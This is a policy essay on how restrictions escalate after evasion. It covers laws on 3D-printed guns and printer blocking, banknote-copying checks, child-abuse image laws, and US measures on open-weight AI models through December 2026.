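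Two other countries already had such laws. In Australia, New South Wales made possession of gun-printing files a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Canada's 2023 law, which has a maximum of ten years, is narrower because it punishes possession only if the person intends to make or traffic guns. That requirement protects journalists and researchers who download a file to study it.

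Gun-control campaigners have also used trademark law against the files. In 2021 Everytown for Gun Safety sued two file-sharing platforms because designers had put its name or logo on gun parts. The platforms settled and agreed to remove those files, but the case did not affect files without the name or logo.

### Gun kits and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Many ghost guns come from kits, which were on sale long before printed guns became reliable. Federal law requires manufacturers to put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, and licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers. Companies avoided both rules by selling kits with an unfinished frame or receiver, which the government did not usually treat as a firearm.

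In April 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule that extended its definition of a firearm to kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns and to unfinished frames and receivers that are easy to complete. Sellers of these products had to add serial numbers and run background checks. Licensed dealers had to put a serial number on any home-made gun they took into stock, whether it came from a kit or a printer. But the rule did not stop people who could legally own guns from making their own, and unlicensed people could still sell a home-made gun without a background check.

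Kit makers and gun owners argued that ATF's rule exceeded the agency's powers under the Gun Control Act of 1968. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. As Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the Court reasoned that the word "weapon" can describe an unfinished object whose intended function is clear. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court did not decide exactly how unfinished a part must be to fall outside it.

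ATF was responding to evasion, and its rule reached sellers the agency had previously left alone. But if the 1968 act had covered these kits all along, as the Court decided, ATF was enforcing what Congress had already enacted, which is closer to ordinary updating than to enforcement creep. The Court's ruling is of limited help to states that want to ban files, because it concerned physical parts and did not address whether instructions for making them are speech.

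### California's five steps

California moved from the finished gun to the parts, then to the tools and files, then to people who help, and finally to printers in general. The committee's analysis lists the main laws, which changed different dimensions at each step:

| Law | Who can be punished | What is covered | Penalties | Third parties | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | People who make a gun without getting a serial number | Home-made guns | Misdemeanour | No new duty | Makers must apply to the state for a number |
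| 2022 | People who knowingly have a gun without a serial number, or help to make one | Unfinished frames and receivers; milling machines built mainly for guns | New criminal offences | Dealers must handle most sales of these parts | Background checks on buyers of parts |
| 2023 | People who share gun files | Gun files; printers built mainly for guns | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 | No new duty | No change |
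| 2025 | People who promote or facilitate unlawful gun-making | Sales of barrels, accessories and gun-making machines | Ten-year gun bans after more offences | Sellers must give notices and check ages | Buyers must prove their age |
| 2026 | Sellers of printers without a block | Nearly all printers sold | None stated | Manufacturers must fit the block | Software checks every print job |

The 2022 law is the clearest case of enforcement creep among the earlier steps. California already required serial numbers on home-made guns, but kit buyers could ignore the requirement. The legislature responded by treating unfinished frames and receivers much like finished guns, so buyers generally had to go through a licensed dealer.

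The law's rule on milling machines was easier to get around because it covered only machines whose "sole or primary function" was making guns. Defense Distributed sells a machine for finishing guns, and in 2024 San Diego County sued the company and related businesses, alleging that they had rebranded the machine as a general-purpose tool to avoid the law. A rule based on a machine's main purpose is weak because much the same machine can make guns or bicycle parts, which makes that purpose hard for legislators to define and easy for sellers to redescribe.

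In 2025, the legislature considered putting more responsibility on websites. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1263* (2025) describes a version of that year's bill that would have presumed, in some circumstances, that a website's owner was liable for information posted there. The owner could have tried to rebut the presumption in court. This would have given owners of sites with user uploads a strong reason to search for gun files and delete them.

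As AB 2047, the 2026 printer law, neared passage, its supporters spoke more explicitly about evasion of existing gun laws. In Everytown for Gun Safety's *Leading the Way* (2026), a volunteer with its affiliate Moms Demand Action praised California's gun laws and said "we cannot allow rapidly evolving technology to create a new way around them". Everytown also argued that people barred from buying guns were using printers to get around those laws. These statements strengthen the case that AB 2047 is an example of enforcement creep.

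### When California's printer law would take effect

The final text of AB 2047 sets out four stages:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every three months whether ASTM, the private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology.
2. If it has, the department decides whether the standard demonstrates that blocking is technologically feasible.
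3. If so, the department has 24 months to set minimum performance requirements, after consulting interested groups.
4. One year later, selling a printer that fails to meet them becomes unlawful.

If ASTM published in mid-2028 and the department took all the time it is allowed, the sales ban would begin in mid-2031. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check, and the ban will probably never begin.

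Kerry Stevenson, who edits the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, is certain the ban will never begin. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), he argues that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible. His prediction is too confident, since legislative staff had heard in June that ASTM planned to publish one in 2028. ASTM could also publish a standard that fails to show the technology is workable, and the ban would still not begin. In August, Fabbaloo speculated that senators had left the decision to ASTM so that they could vote for the bill and blame someone else if it had no effect.

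Californians can keep and use the printers they already own, but selling them could be harder. The June version exempted private resales of older printers. The final text does not, and its ban covers any transfer for payment. Someone who sold an old printer to a neighbour after the ban began might therefore break the law, though giving it away would be legal. The department can create exceptions by regulation, and second-hand sales are an obvious candidate.

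AB 2047 as enacted does not specify a penalty. State lawyers could probably sue a business under California's general law on unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. AB 2047 does not make it a crime to disable a block, because legislators dropped that offence. A person who disabled a block and then printed a gun could still be prosecuted under the earlier laws against unlicensed gun-making.

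Regulation could restore some of what legislators removed. The department may add requirements that ASTM's standard lacks, borrow from another state's standard, or make manufacturers certify each model. Like the delayed sales ban, these powers are part of the original decision and not enforcement creep, but they could let the department make the law considerably stricter without another vote.

The law also relaxes the 2023 restriction on sharing gun files by allowing people to distribute them solely to develop and test blocking technology or to maintain a library of files for that purpose. A program that recognises banned designs needs examples to compare with, so enforcing the law requires a collection of the files the state wants to suppress.

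### New York and other states

New York became the first state to require blocks in printers when the governor signed the state budget in May 2026. Its law combines that requirement with criminal penalties for people who make printed guns or share the files. The state had already banned guns without serial numbers and unfinished receivers in 2021. The 2026 law extends the restrictions on all five dimensions:

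- Who can be punished: people who distribute or sell gun-printing code without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence.
- What is covered: gun-printing code, the major components of a gun, and new printers.
- How severe the penalties are: making a ghost gun or distributing the code is a felony, and a seller faces a $5,000 civil penalty for each printer without a block.
- Which third parties must police: companies that make or sell printers.
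- How far ordinary people are monitored: software would check every file before printing.

The printer requirement could begin in 2029 unless the state's experts delay it. Barros Farrar reports that critics fear the penalties for sharing files could affect journalists and researchers who study printed guns. California treats sharing files as a civil matter, so the two states' penalties differ greatly in severity, though their printer rules are similar.

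Five other states passed laws on home-made guns in 2026, according to States Newsroom:

| State | New restriction |
|---|---|
| Maine | Serial numbers on all home-made guns, and no sales without them |
| Washington | No use of printers or milling machines to make certain guns and conversion devices; limits on the files |
| Virginia | No making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, or unfinished frames and receivers |
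| Colorado | No use of printers to make guns, unfinished parts, large magazines or rapid-fire devices |
| New Jersey | No possession of gun-printing files without a licence |

A Minnesota bill failed, and most states still had no special rule for printed guns as of June. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) cites Everytown figures showing that 11 states generally prohibited the guns and another six required serial numbers on them.

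Printing has also led states to restrict ordinary factory-made guns. A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire continuously, and people can print one at home. Federal law already treats these devices as machine guns. California went further in 2025 with a law against certain pistols that are easy to convert, and Maryland and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2026. These laws affect people who want an unmodified pistol, because other people use the same model to evade the ban on machine guns. They meet the test for enforcement creep more clearly than many of the laws on printers.

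Rules on printers can also affect people in states that never adopted them. California and New York are large markets, and a manufacturer may find it cheaper to put the block in every machine than to make separate versions. Barros Farrar thinks this is likely.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A printer owner usually downloads or draws a three-dimensional design. A program called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and writes instructions for where the printer should deposit plastic. A blocking system would compare the design or the instructions with a library of gun parts and prevent the printer from making anything too similar.

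The software compares shapes, so it can recognise a part even if the file has been renamed. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-recognition technology, told Lieb that geometric search was mature and ready for this use. Physna could profit from a legal requirement to install such software, so an independent test would be more convincing.

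If the software blocks only very close matches to the gun parts in its library, it will miss parts that differ from them, but if it also blocks looser matches, it will reject more harmless objects, because many gun parts are simple shapes. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives pipes and wall hooks as examples of household objects that the software might block. The Public Safety Committee's staff expected errors of both kinds and could find no performance standards for such software.

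Even accurate software could block more harmless print jobs than gun parts, because very few people print guns. In a made-up example, Californians print 10 million objects a year, 1,000 of which are gun parts, and the software catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. It would stop 950 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so more than nine out of ten blocked jobs would be mistakes. An inventor could probably get a single mistake corrected, but a company that prints thousands of replacement parts might need a quick way to appeal.

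Skilled users will be able to evade the check, and even some supporters of the laws accept this. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' measures, told Lieb "it's not going to work" and called the legislation more of a political statement than anything else. California's legislators lowered the standard as they amended the bill. EFF noted that an early version required detection software to stop a technically skilled user, while a later one required only a substantial reduction in foreseeable attempts to get around it. The final law lets the department set the required level of performance.

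### Who would see the files

Opponents say every print job would have to go to a company's servers for checking. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the committee that printers lack the computing power to compare a design with a large and changing library. Fabbaloo agrees that printers would need to be online and send their files to an outside service. The manufacturer, or anyone who broke into its systems, could then see customers' designs for medical devices, unreleased products or protest material.

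The law allows any built-in measure that prevents a printer from starting a job until software has checked the file, so the check does not have to be done remotely. The June version described two designs, one with the software in the printer and the other with it in the slicer, which normally runs on the user's own computer. An ordinary computer has far more processing power than a typical home printer. It could download updates to a list of banned shapes, as antivirus software does for new viruses, and check each design without sending it anywhere.

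The opponents are right that manufacturers have practical reasons to prefer remote checking. It would let them update the library immediately, keep the gun files off customers' computers and make the software harder for users to study. ASTM's standard and the department's regulations could therefore matter more for privacy than the law itself. Requiring checks to happen on the user's computer, with no record sent to the manufacturer, would remove much of the privacy risk, though it would probably make the block easier to defeat.

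Checking files on the owner's computer would still leave owners with less control. Owners could avoid the check by installing printer software without it, so manufacturers would have a reason to lock the machine. EFF fears that such a lock would exclude the free, volunteer-written software many owners use. The coalition compared this to copyright locks that limit what people can do with devices they own. Manufacturers could also use the lock to make customers buy materials and repairs from them.

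### What the gun figures show

The usual figures combine printed guns with guns from kits, and each has other limits:

| Measure | Change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost guns recovered in California | 3 in 2013, nearly 11,000 in 2021, then a 23% fall by 2023 | Does not separate printed guns from kits |
| Home-made guns that police sent for federal tracing | About 1,600 in 2017, nearly 27,500 in 2023 | Does not separate printed guns from kits; police choose which guns to submit |
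| Printed guns in Everytown's data | Up 1,000% between 2020 and 2024 | Covers only 20 cities |

The last figure comes from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026). A 1,000% rise means recoveries were 11 times as high as before, which can still be a small number if few printed guns existed at the start.

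Police submitted about 92,700 home-made guns for federal tracing from 2017 to 2023. States Newsroom reports that tracing linked them to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent ones, or about 6% of the total. Police also submit guns they seize for other reasons, such as illegal possession, so the total is a poor measure of violence. Police may also have become better at recognising and reporting home-made guns, which would make the growth in their numbers look faster than it was.

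Rising crime alone cannot explain California's increase in ghost guns. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of crime guns of all kinds rose by 30%, while ghost guns rose by 592%. Ghost guns' share of crime guns grew from 0.01% in 2013 to 18.5% in 2021.

### Whether the kit rules reduced ghost guns

The rules on kits probably explain some of the later fall in recoveries in California, but the timing makes it hard to say how much. Recoveries peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, so they seem to have started falling slightly before California's law on parts took effect at the end of June 2022. The federal rule followed in August. But several Californian cities had already restricted kits, and some sellers may have stopped selling in the state because they expected tougher laws.

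California's ghost-gun recoveries fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023, while the number of suspected ghost guns that police nationwide submitted for federal tracing rose from about 20,000 to nearly 27,500. The federal rule applied in every state, so it cannot by itself explain why California did better. The state's own law is a plausible reason, although recoveries and trace submissions measure slightly different things.

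The 2022 law also gave police a new reason to seize guns without serial numbers, by making it an offence to knowingly possess one. California counts a gun seized for illegal possession as a crime gun even if nobody used it in another crime, so the law should have made some recoveries more likely. Recoveries fell anyway, which strengthens the case that fewer ghost guns were in circulation.

Other causes could have contributed. Gun violence declined from its pandemic peak, so police may have recovered fewer guns of every kind. Lawsuits also put pressure on kit companies. Los Angeles sued Polymer80, the leading maker, in 2021, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $5 million and stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. Because a few companies made many of the kits, the city could limit supply by suing them, without searching anyone's home.

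Printed guns lack that chokepoint, so success against kits does not show that a similar approach would work against files. Evidence on the print block itself will not exist for years. A fair test would count printed guns separately, compare states that require the block with similar states that don't, and account for the many printers sold before the rules began.

### The police chiefs and the digital-rights groups

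The California Police Chiefs Association argued that the state should act before anyone prints a gun. Police may learn of a printed gun only after a shooting, and it is harder to trace without a serial number. The chiefs said that a block would prevent some of this and still let people own printers and use them lawfully. Barros Farrar adds that a block need not stop everyone, because removing the easiest option can deter people unwilling to make much effort.

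That argument is strongest for teenagers and other inexperienced users. Everytown described a San Diego investigation in which police accused a 16-year-old student of supplying firearms and found printed gun frames and conversion devices. A block might deter a student who planned to download a file and print it on a new machine. It would be much less likely to stop someone who made guns as a business and could pay for technical help.

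Some of the supporters' examples had less to do with printing. Bauer-Kahan cited a police operation in Santa Rosa that found three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. If that description is accurate, most of the guns once had serial numbers and probably came from a factory. A print block would have done little about them, though the printers may have made parts for the others.

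EFF and its allies pointed out that unlicensed gun-making was already illegal. They argued that under the bill, gun designers would keep finding new ways around the detection software, while every other printer owner lived with the checks. They also warned that the state or manufacturers could extend the list of banned shapes. Barros Farrar found no current plans to do so, but reported that critics worry about repair parts and the printed whistles used at protests against immigration enforcement.

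Gun-rights groups had different objections. The National Rifle Association said that making guns at home is an old American tradition and that the printer laws would restrict only people who obey them. William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation, which represented Defense Distributed, told States Newsroom that enforcing existing laws against violent crime and imposing prison time would deter offenders better. Nagin's evidence supports catching more offenders but gives little reason to expect longer sentences to deter much crime.

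The police chiefs have a reasonable case that the block would stop some inexperienced gunmakers, and EFF has a strong case that determined ones would get around it. The benefits would also arrive slowly, because the printers already in Californian homes could go on printing without a check for as long as they last. Lieb reports an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million.

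## What the five cases share and where they differ

Laws on printed guns have tightened on all five dimensions, whereas the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption and never imposed similar controls at home. The other cases fall between these two. Each entry in this table compares the earliest rules with those on the books in December 2026 and gives the year of the most important change. The first row covers federal drug law because the federal alcohol ban was repealed in 1933.

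| Case | Who can be punished | What is covered | Penalties | Third parties | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs | Tightened, 1988 | Tightened, 1986 | Tightened, 1986 | Tightened, 1986 | Tightened, 1956 |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Tightened, 2006 | Tightened, 2006 | Tightened, 1996 | Tightened, 2006 | Tightened, 2006 |
| File-sharing | Tightened, 2009 | Tightened, 2025 | Loosened, 2013 | Tightened, 2024 | Tightened, 2010 |
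| Encryption | Loosened, 2000 | Loosened, 2000 | Unchanged (bill failed, 1997) | Unchanged (bill failed, 1997) | Unchanged (bill failed, 1997) |
| Printed guns | Tightened, 2026 | Tightened, 2026 | Tightened, 2026 | Tightened, 2026 | Tightened, 2026 |

Of the 25 entries, 19 show tightening, three show loosening and three show no change. Penalties rose in three cases, and every other dimension tightened in four. Duties on third parties are the strongest candidate for the most common kind of tightening, because they would have grown in all five cases if the encryption row included the British law behind Apple's secret notice. With that law included, monitoring would arguably have grown in all five too.

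Each entry in the table leaves out a good deal of detail. Congress cut drug penalties three times, and the printer checks have not started anywhere. The penalties entry for file sharing is the most debatable because that row combines several countries. France stopped disconnecting people for failing to secure their internet connections, but American statutory damages have stayed at their 1999 level.

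Duties on intermediaries clearly replaced penalties on users only in the file-sharing case. American record companies stopped their mass lawsuits against users in 2008 and turned to internet providers, and European courts later extended blocking to DNS services and VPNs. In drug law both expanded together, since the 1986 act that set new minimum sentences also gave banks new duties. New York's 2026 gun law also expanded both, and it banned possessing gun files with intent to make guns without a licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). California was closer to the file-sharing pattern, because its legislators dropped the crime of disabling a printer's block but kept the manufacturers' duty to install one.

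### Six possible explanations

Five cases are too few to separate six causes, but they can show which explanations have serious exceptions.

Mass demand should increase evasion, and with it the pressure to escalate. Printed guns fit this pattern worst, because restrictions on them have grown on every dimension even though few people make them. Mass demand can also reduce the pressure to escalate. Drinkers helped end Prohibition, and cannabis users became too familiar to seem dangerous. Large numbers seem to protect users from punishment better than from monitoring. The record companies could sue only a tiny fraction of file-sharers, so they looked for others to police them.

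When a technology depends on a few intermediaries, a government has someone to regulate, but those companies can also organise against it. Encryption is the main exception, since large software companies would have been easy to regulate but instead helped defeat the controls. A chokepoint also doesn't always keep a restriction narrow. Few factories can make pseudoephedrine, yet the rules spread from bulk suppliers to nearly every shop that sold it, partly because manufacturers had won an exemption for finished medicines.

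Where people can get a legal substitute, they have less reason to evade a ban. Streaming replaced some music piracy, and copyright enforcement has since grown most in sport, where viewers need several subscriptions. But laws against printed guns have passed even though most American adults can buy a factory-made gun legally. A legal market doesn't help someone who is barred from owning a gun or wants one that police can't trace. A substitute can even become a new way to evade the ban, as intoxicating hemp drinks did.

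Courts helped to free encryption source code, but they have done much less to limit copyright enforcement. The French Constitutional Council struck down Hadopi's power to disconnect households, but parliament gave that power to judges three months later. A Paris court has itself since extended site-blocking. A court ruling puts a lasting limit on a restriction only if legislators can't easily rewrite the measure.

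Companies can be powerful allies for users, but only while both want the same thing. Opponents with money at stake defeated both the FBI's encryption proposal and SOPA. The makers of cold remedies also had money at stake, but controls on their product grew for 18 years, and they protected their sales partly by paying for the system that tracks their customers.

The last explanation is a visible harm that keeps renewing the demand for action, such as overdoses, laboratory fires or shootings. Copyright fits this explanation worst, because enforcement has expanded for more than 25 years even though piracy doesn't kill anyone. A persistent, well-funded victim can have a similar effect, such as a football league that loses money every weekend and can afford to go back to court every season. The harm doesn't have to be increasing, since American overdose deaths were already falling when the government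 began attacking suspected drug boats.

Only encryption combined respectable users, rich opponents and sympathetic judges, so the other cases can't show which of these mattered most.

### Banknotes and the machines that copy them

All five cases are well known because control was difficult, so they could make escalation look more common or more punitive than it usually is. The protection of banknotes is a much less well-known example. In the early 1990s, colour copying was becoming cheap enough for small offices and homes, and central banks feared widespread amateur counterfeiting. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mainly on official documents, describes how manufacturers proposed a "voluntary arrangement" because they worried that governments might restrict their products. The arrangement seems to have begun in 1993.

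Under this arrangement, many colour copiers and laser printers add a pattern of microscopic yellow dots to every page. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains how researchers decoded the pattern on one range of Xerox machines and found that it recorded the serial number, date and time. Police who found a forged note could scan it, use special software to identify the manufacturer, and ask the company which machine had printed it. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software.

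Other checks stop the copying itself. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles called the EURion constellation, and colour photocopiers that detect it will not copy them. Home scanners and printers then improved, and small-scale counterfeiting grew. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) describes how the checks spread from copiers to home equipment and to image editors such as Photoshop. Central banks had authorised work on a system for personal computers in May 2000. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it, says that manufacturers adopted it voluntarily and that it cannot track users.

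The currency-detection software was easy to evade but rarely interfered with legitimate use. In the tests reported in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), modest distortions got a banknote image past the check, but no harmless image triggered it. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said that earlier versions of the detection software had produced unacceptably many false alarms.

The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to require manufacturers and importers to include the system in their products, and its *Euro banknotes* (2004) reports a public consultation on an EU law that would do so. The central banks' group still describes adoption as voluntary, and the ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025) confirms that the technology remains in use.

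Counterfeiting has since become rarer. Authorities removed about 618,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in the year to June 2004, or roughly 69 for every million genuine ones. In 2025 the figure was 14 per million, according to Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The checks in copiers and software may have helped, but so may the better security features on notes that central banks have issued since 2013.

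On the five dimensions, banknote detection widened its coverage, recruited more companies and monitored ordinary people, but created no new offence for printer owners. Banknotes are unusually suited to this approach. Central banks design them and can add a mark that machines can detect, whereas people who design printed guns have no reason to mark their files. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for a close copy of a banknote, so few people object to the checks. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that New York's printer rule, like copy protection, tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Banknote detection has the same weakness, but it is still useful because it only has to discourage casual counterfeiters. Shops and banks can catch many of the notes that other counterfeiters make.

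The tracking dots were more troubling. By 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros, a clear example of function creep. EFF's *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* noted that no American law limited the dots to counterfeiting cases. A history of the dots found no evidence that elected officials had ever weighed their pros and cons. Banknote controls therefore suggest that the famous cases exaggerate how often a restriction leads to harsher punishment, but not how often it leads to more monitoring.

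### Images of child sexual abuse

Restrictions on images of child sexual abuse have grown with very wide public support and little organised opposition. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The History of the Child Pornography Guidelines* (2009) begins with a 1977 act that banned using children to make these images or trafficking in them. In 1984 Congress extended the law to people who made or traded the images without seeking money, and in 1986 it raised the minimum sentence for repeat offenders from two years to five.

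Possessing child pornography became a federal crime in 1990. That year the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's possession law in *Osborne v. Ohio*, partly because the trade had gone underground and the state could no longer suppress it by pursuing only producers and distributors. That is the reasoning behind enforcement creep. The Court also relied on the lasting harm the images do to the children in them, which would have justified a possession offence even if the earlier laws had worked better.

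In 2003 Congress introduced a five-year minimum for receiving or distributing child pornography and tried to stop judges from going below the sentencing guidelines. Sentences then grew without further legislation. The guidelines add time for features that once distinguished the worst offenders, such as using a computer, and technology made those features almost universal. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) found that more than 95% of people sentenced in 2019 for offences other than production received the increase for using a computer. Between 2005 and 2019 the average guideline minimum rose from 98 months to 136, and the average sentence from 91 to 103. Reason's *The Number of Men in Federal Prison* reports that the number of federal prisoners serving time for these offences rose from 1,259 in 2004 to 8,508 in 2016.

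The average sentence rose more slowly than the guidelines because judges resisted. The Supreme Court had made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and by 2019 only 30% of offenders received a sentence within the recommended range. Sentences also depended heavily on the charge. Receiving an image carries the five-year minimum and possessing one carries none, although the Commission found that the conduct is usually indistinguishable. It asked Congress in 2012 to align the two penalties, but Congress had not done so by 2021. Judges in the 1920s and prosecutors in drug cases also softened harsh laws in practice. Voters eventually demanded changes to those laws, but hardly anyone campaigns for people convicted of these offences.

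Technology companies now do much of the detection. Programs such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped to develop in 2009, turn each known image into a numerical fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint among customers' files. American law requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them, and they send tens of millions of reports a year. Britain now has an offence covering AI models made to produce such images.

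This history differs from file-sharing because penalties on users rose while companies took on more of the policing. It also fits Volokh's enforcement-need slippery slope poorly, because very few people opposed a ban. Most voters supported strict enforcement from the start, so continued evasion led to wider controls without any campaign for repeal.

These two examples reduce the selection problem but don't remove it, because both controls expanded and both are well documented. A ban that most people obeyed, or that legislators left alone after people evaded it, would attract much less research. To estimate how often bans escalate, researchers would have to list bans at the time they were passed and follow all of them.

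### Evasion or growing harm

Some of the expansion in the five cases was a response to harm. This table sets out the evidence for each explanation before seven important measures or proposals:

| Measure | Evidence of evasion | Evidence of growing harm | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones Act, 1929 | Bootleggers escaped with light fines | Drinking had partly recovered | Creep |
| Drug minimums, 1986 | Little | Crack and rising violent crime | Harm |
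| FBI encryption proposal, 1997 | Encryption could defeat wiretaps | Mostly predictions | Creep, but in wiretap law |
| Retail limits on pseudoephedrine, 2006 | Blister packs were exempt from earlier limits | Laboratory incidents had passed 24,000 a year | Impossible to separate |
| California's law on gun parts, 2022 | Kit buyers ignored the serial-number rule | Ghost guns recovered rose by 592% in two years | Mainly creep |
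| French orders to DNS services and VPNs, 2024–2025 | Customers used them to avoid blocks | Broadcasters' losses, which are hard to measure | Creep |
| California's printer law, 2026 | People printed guns despite earlier laws | Printed guns rose in 20 cities, but ghost guns fell statewide | Mainly creep |

In several cases the same event is evidence of both evasion and harm. A methamphetamine laboratory shows that someone has evaded the controls on ingredients, and it can also burn down a house. Legislators might have restricted cold tablets in 2006 because of the fires and poisoned children even if no earlier law had existed. Banknote checks on home computers are equally hard to classify, because better scanners and printers made counterfeiting more common and also gave counterfeiters a way around the checks in copiers.

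Politicians' statements do not always make clear why they support a law. When the governor signed California's printer law, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, said that a printed gun "doesn't have a serial number or a paper trail" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). She may have been objecting that people were avoiding the serial-number rule, or arguing that printed guns are especially dangerous.

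A new rule is more informative when it closely matches the way people were evading the old one. French customers switched to public DNS services, and a court ordered those services to block the same kind of sites. The 1986 rule on chemical lookalikes matched the chemists' method just as closely, but the minimum sentences in the same act closed no particular loophole.

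## Restrictions on open-weight AI up to December 2026

In December 2026, people in the United States and Europe can legally download, run and alter almost any open-weight model, including Chinese ones. The exceptions are narrow. The US Defense Department may not use certain foreign models, some other American departments have banned Chinese models from their own systems, and Britain has made it a crime to possess a model made for producing images of child sexual abuse. Most other restrictions are still bills, drafts or threats:

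| Status | Measure | Effect on someone who downloads a model |
|---|---|---|
| In force | US defence ban on Chinese and Russian AI (2025) | None outside defence work |
| In force | EU AI Act | None, unless they retrain the model heavily |
| In force | UK offence on models made for child abuse images | Up to 5 years in prison for possessing one |
| In force | US rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | None |
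| Proposed | Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | None outside defence work, where the ban would reach derivative models |
| Proposed | H.R. 10670 | None, unless they sell software to the federal government |
| Proposed | Senate draft on unsafe models | Could stop a model from being released at all |
| Proposed | Senator Hawley's bill (2025) | Could make downloading a Chinese model a crime |
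| Threatened | US sanctions over distillation | Uncertain |

None of these measures would ban open-weight models as such.

### An export rule that left out published weights

The first American export rule on model weights exempted weights that anyone could already download. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of some closed models. The rule covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. To reach that number in about two months, a developer would need roughly 20,000 chips running at full speed, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

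The department already left most published software, including encryption programs, outside its rules. It judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because a foreign customer who could not get the closed model could download the open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control.

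The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much tougher bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties under export-control law of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's weights might be a crime, because it could count as importing them. The bill attracted too little support, and Congress has not passed it. It was not an example of enforcement creep, because it proposed harsh punishment of users from the start, when there was no earlier ban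 to evade.

Section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026 prohibits the armed forces from using Chinese and Russian AI systems and names DeepSeek. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes it as the first statutory ban by the US government on specific foreign AI products.

### The June directive on two closed models

The government's most drastic action of 2026 was against closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that this included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers until 1 July.

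Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so letting them use the model is not obviously an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that if the controls applied to the models themselves, this would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

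The directive did not directly affect open-weight models. Businesses running these models on their own machines could keep using them, while Anthropic's customers lost the models they were using. Controls on closed models can therefore give customers a reason to switch to open ones, which would be a form of displacement.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of distillation

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics considered it about as good as the best publicly available models of early 2026. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is common and not illegal in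 itself, but Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build a competitor.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to evade detection. Anthropic had previously accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user might reach, so a company has to look for patterns across accounts to detect distillation. The earlier accusation makes the one about K3 more plausible but does not prove it.

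Within hours of Kratsios's statement, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "open source is not open season on American IP". He said that where distillation amounted to theft, the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that Americans often need a licence to supply. In April, before K3, Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) had already described a draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copied American models and consider sanctioning them.

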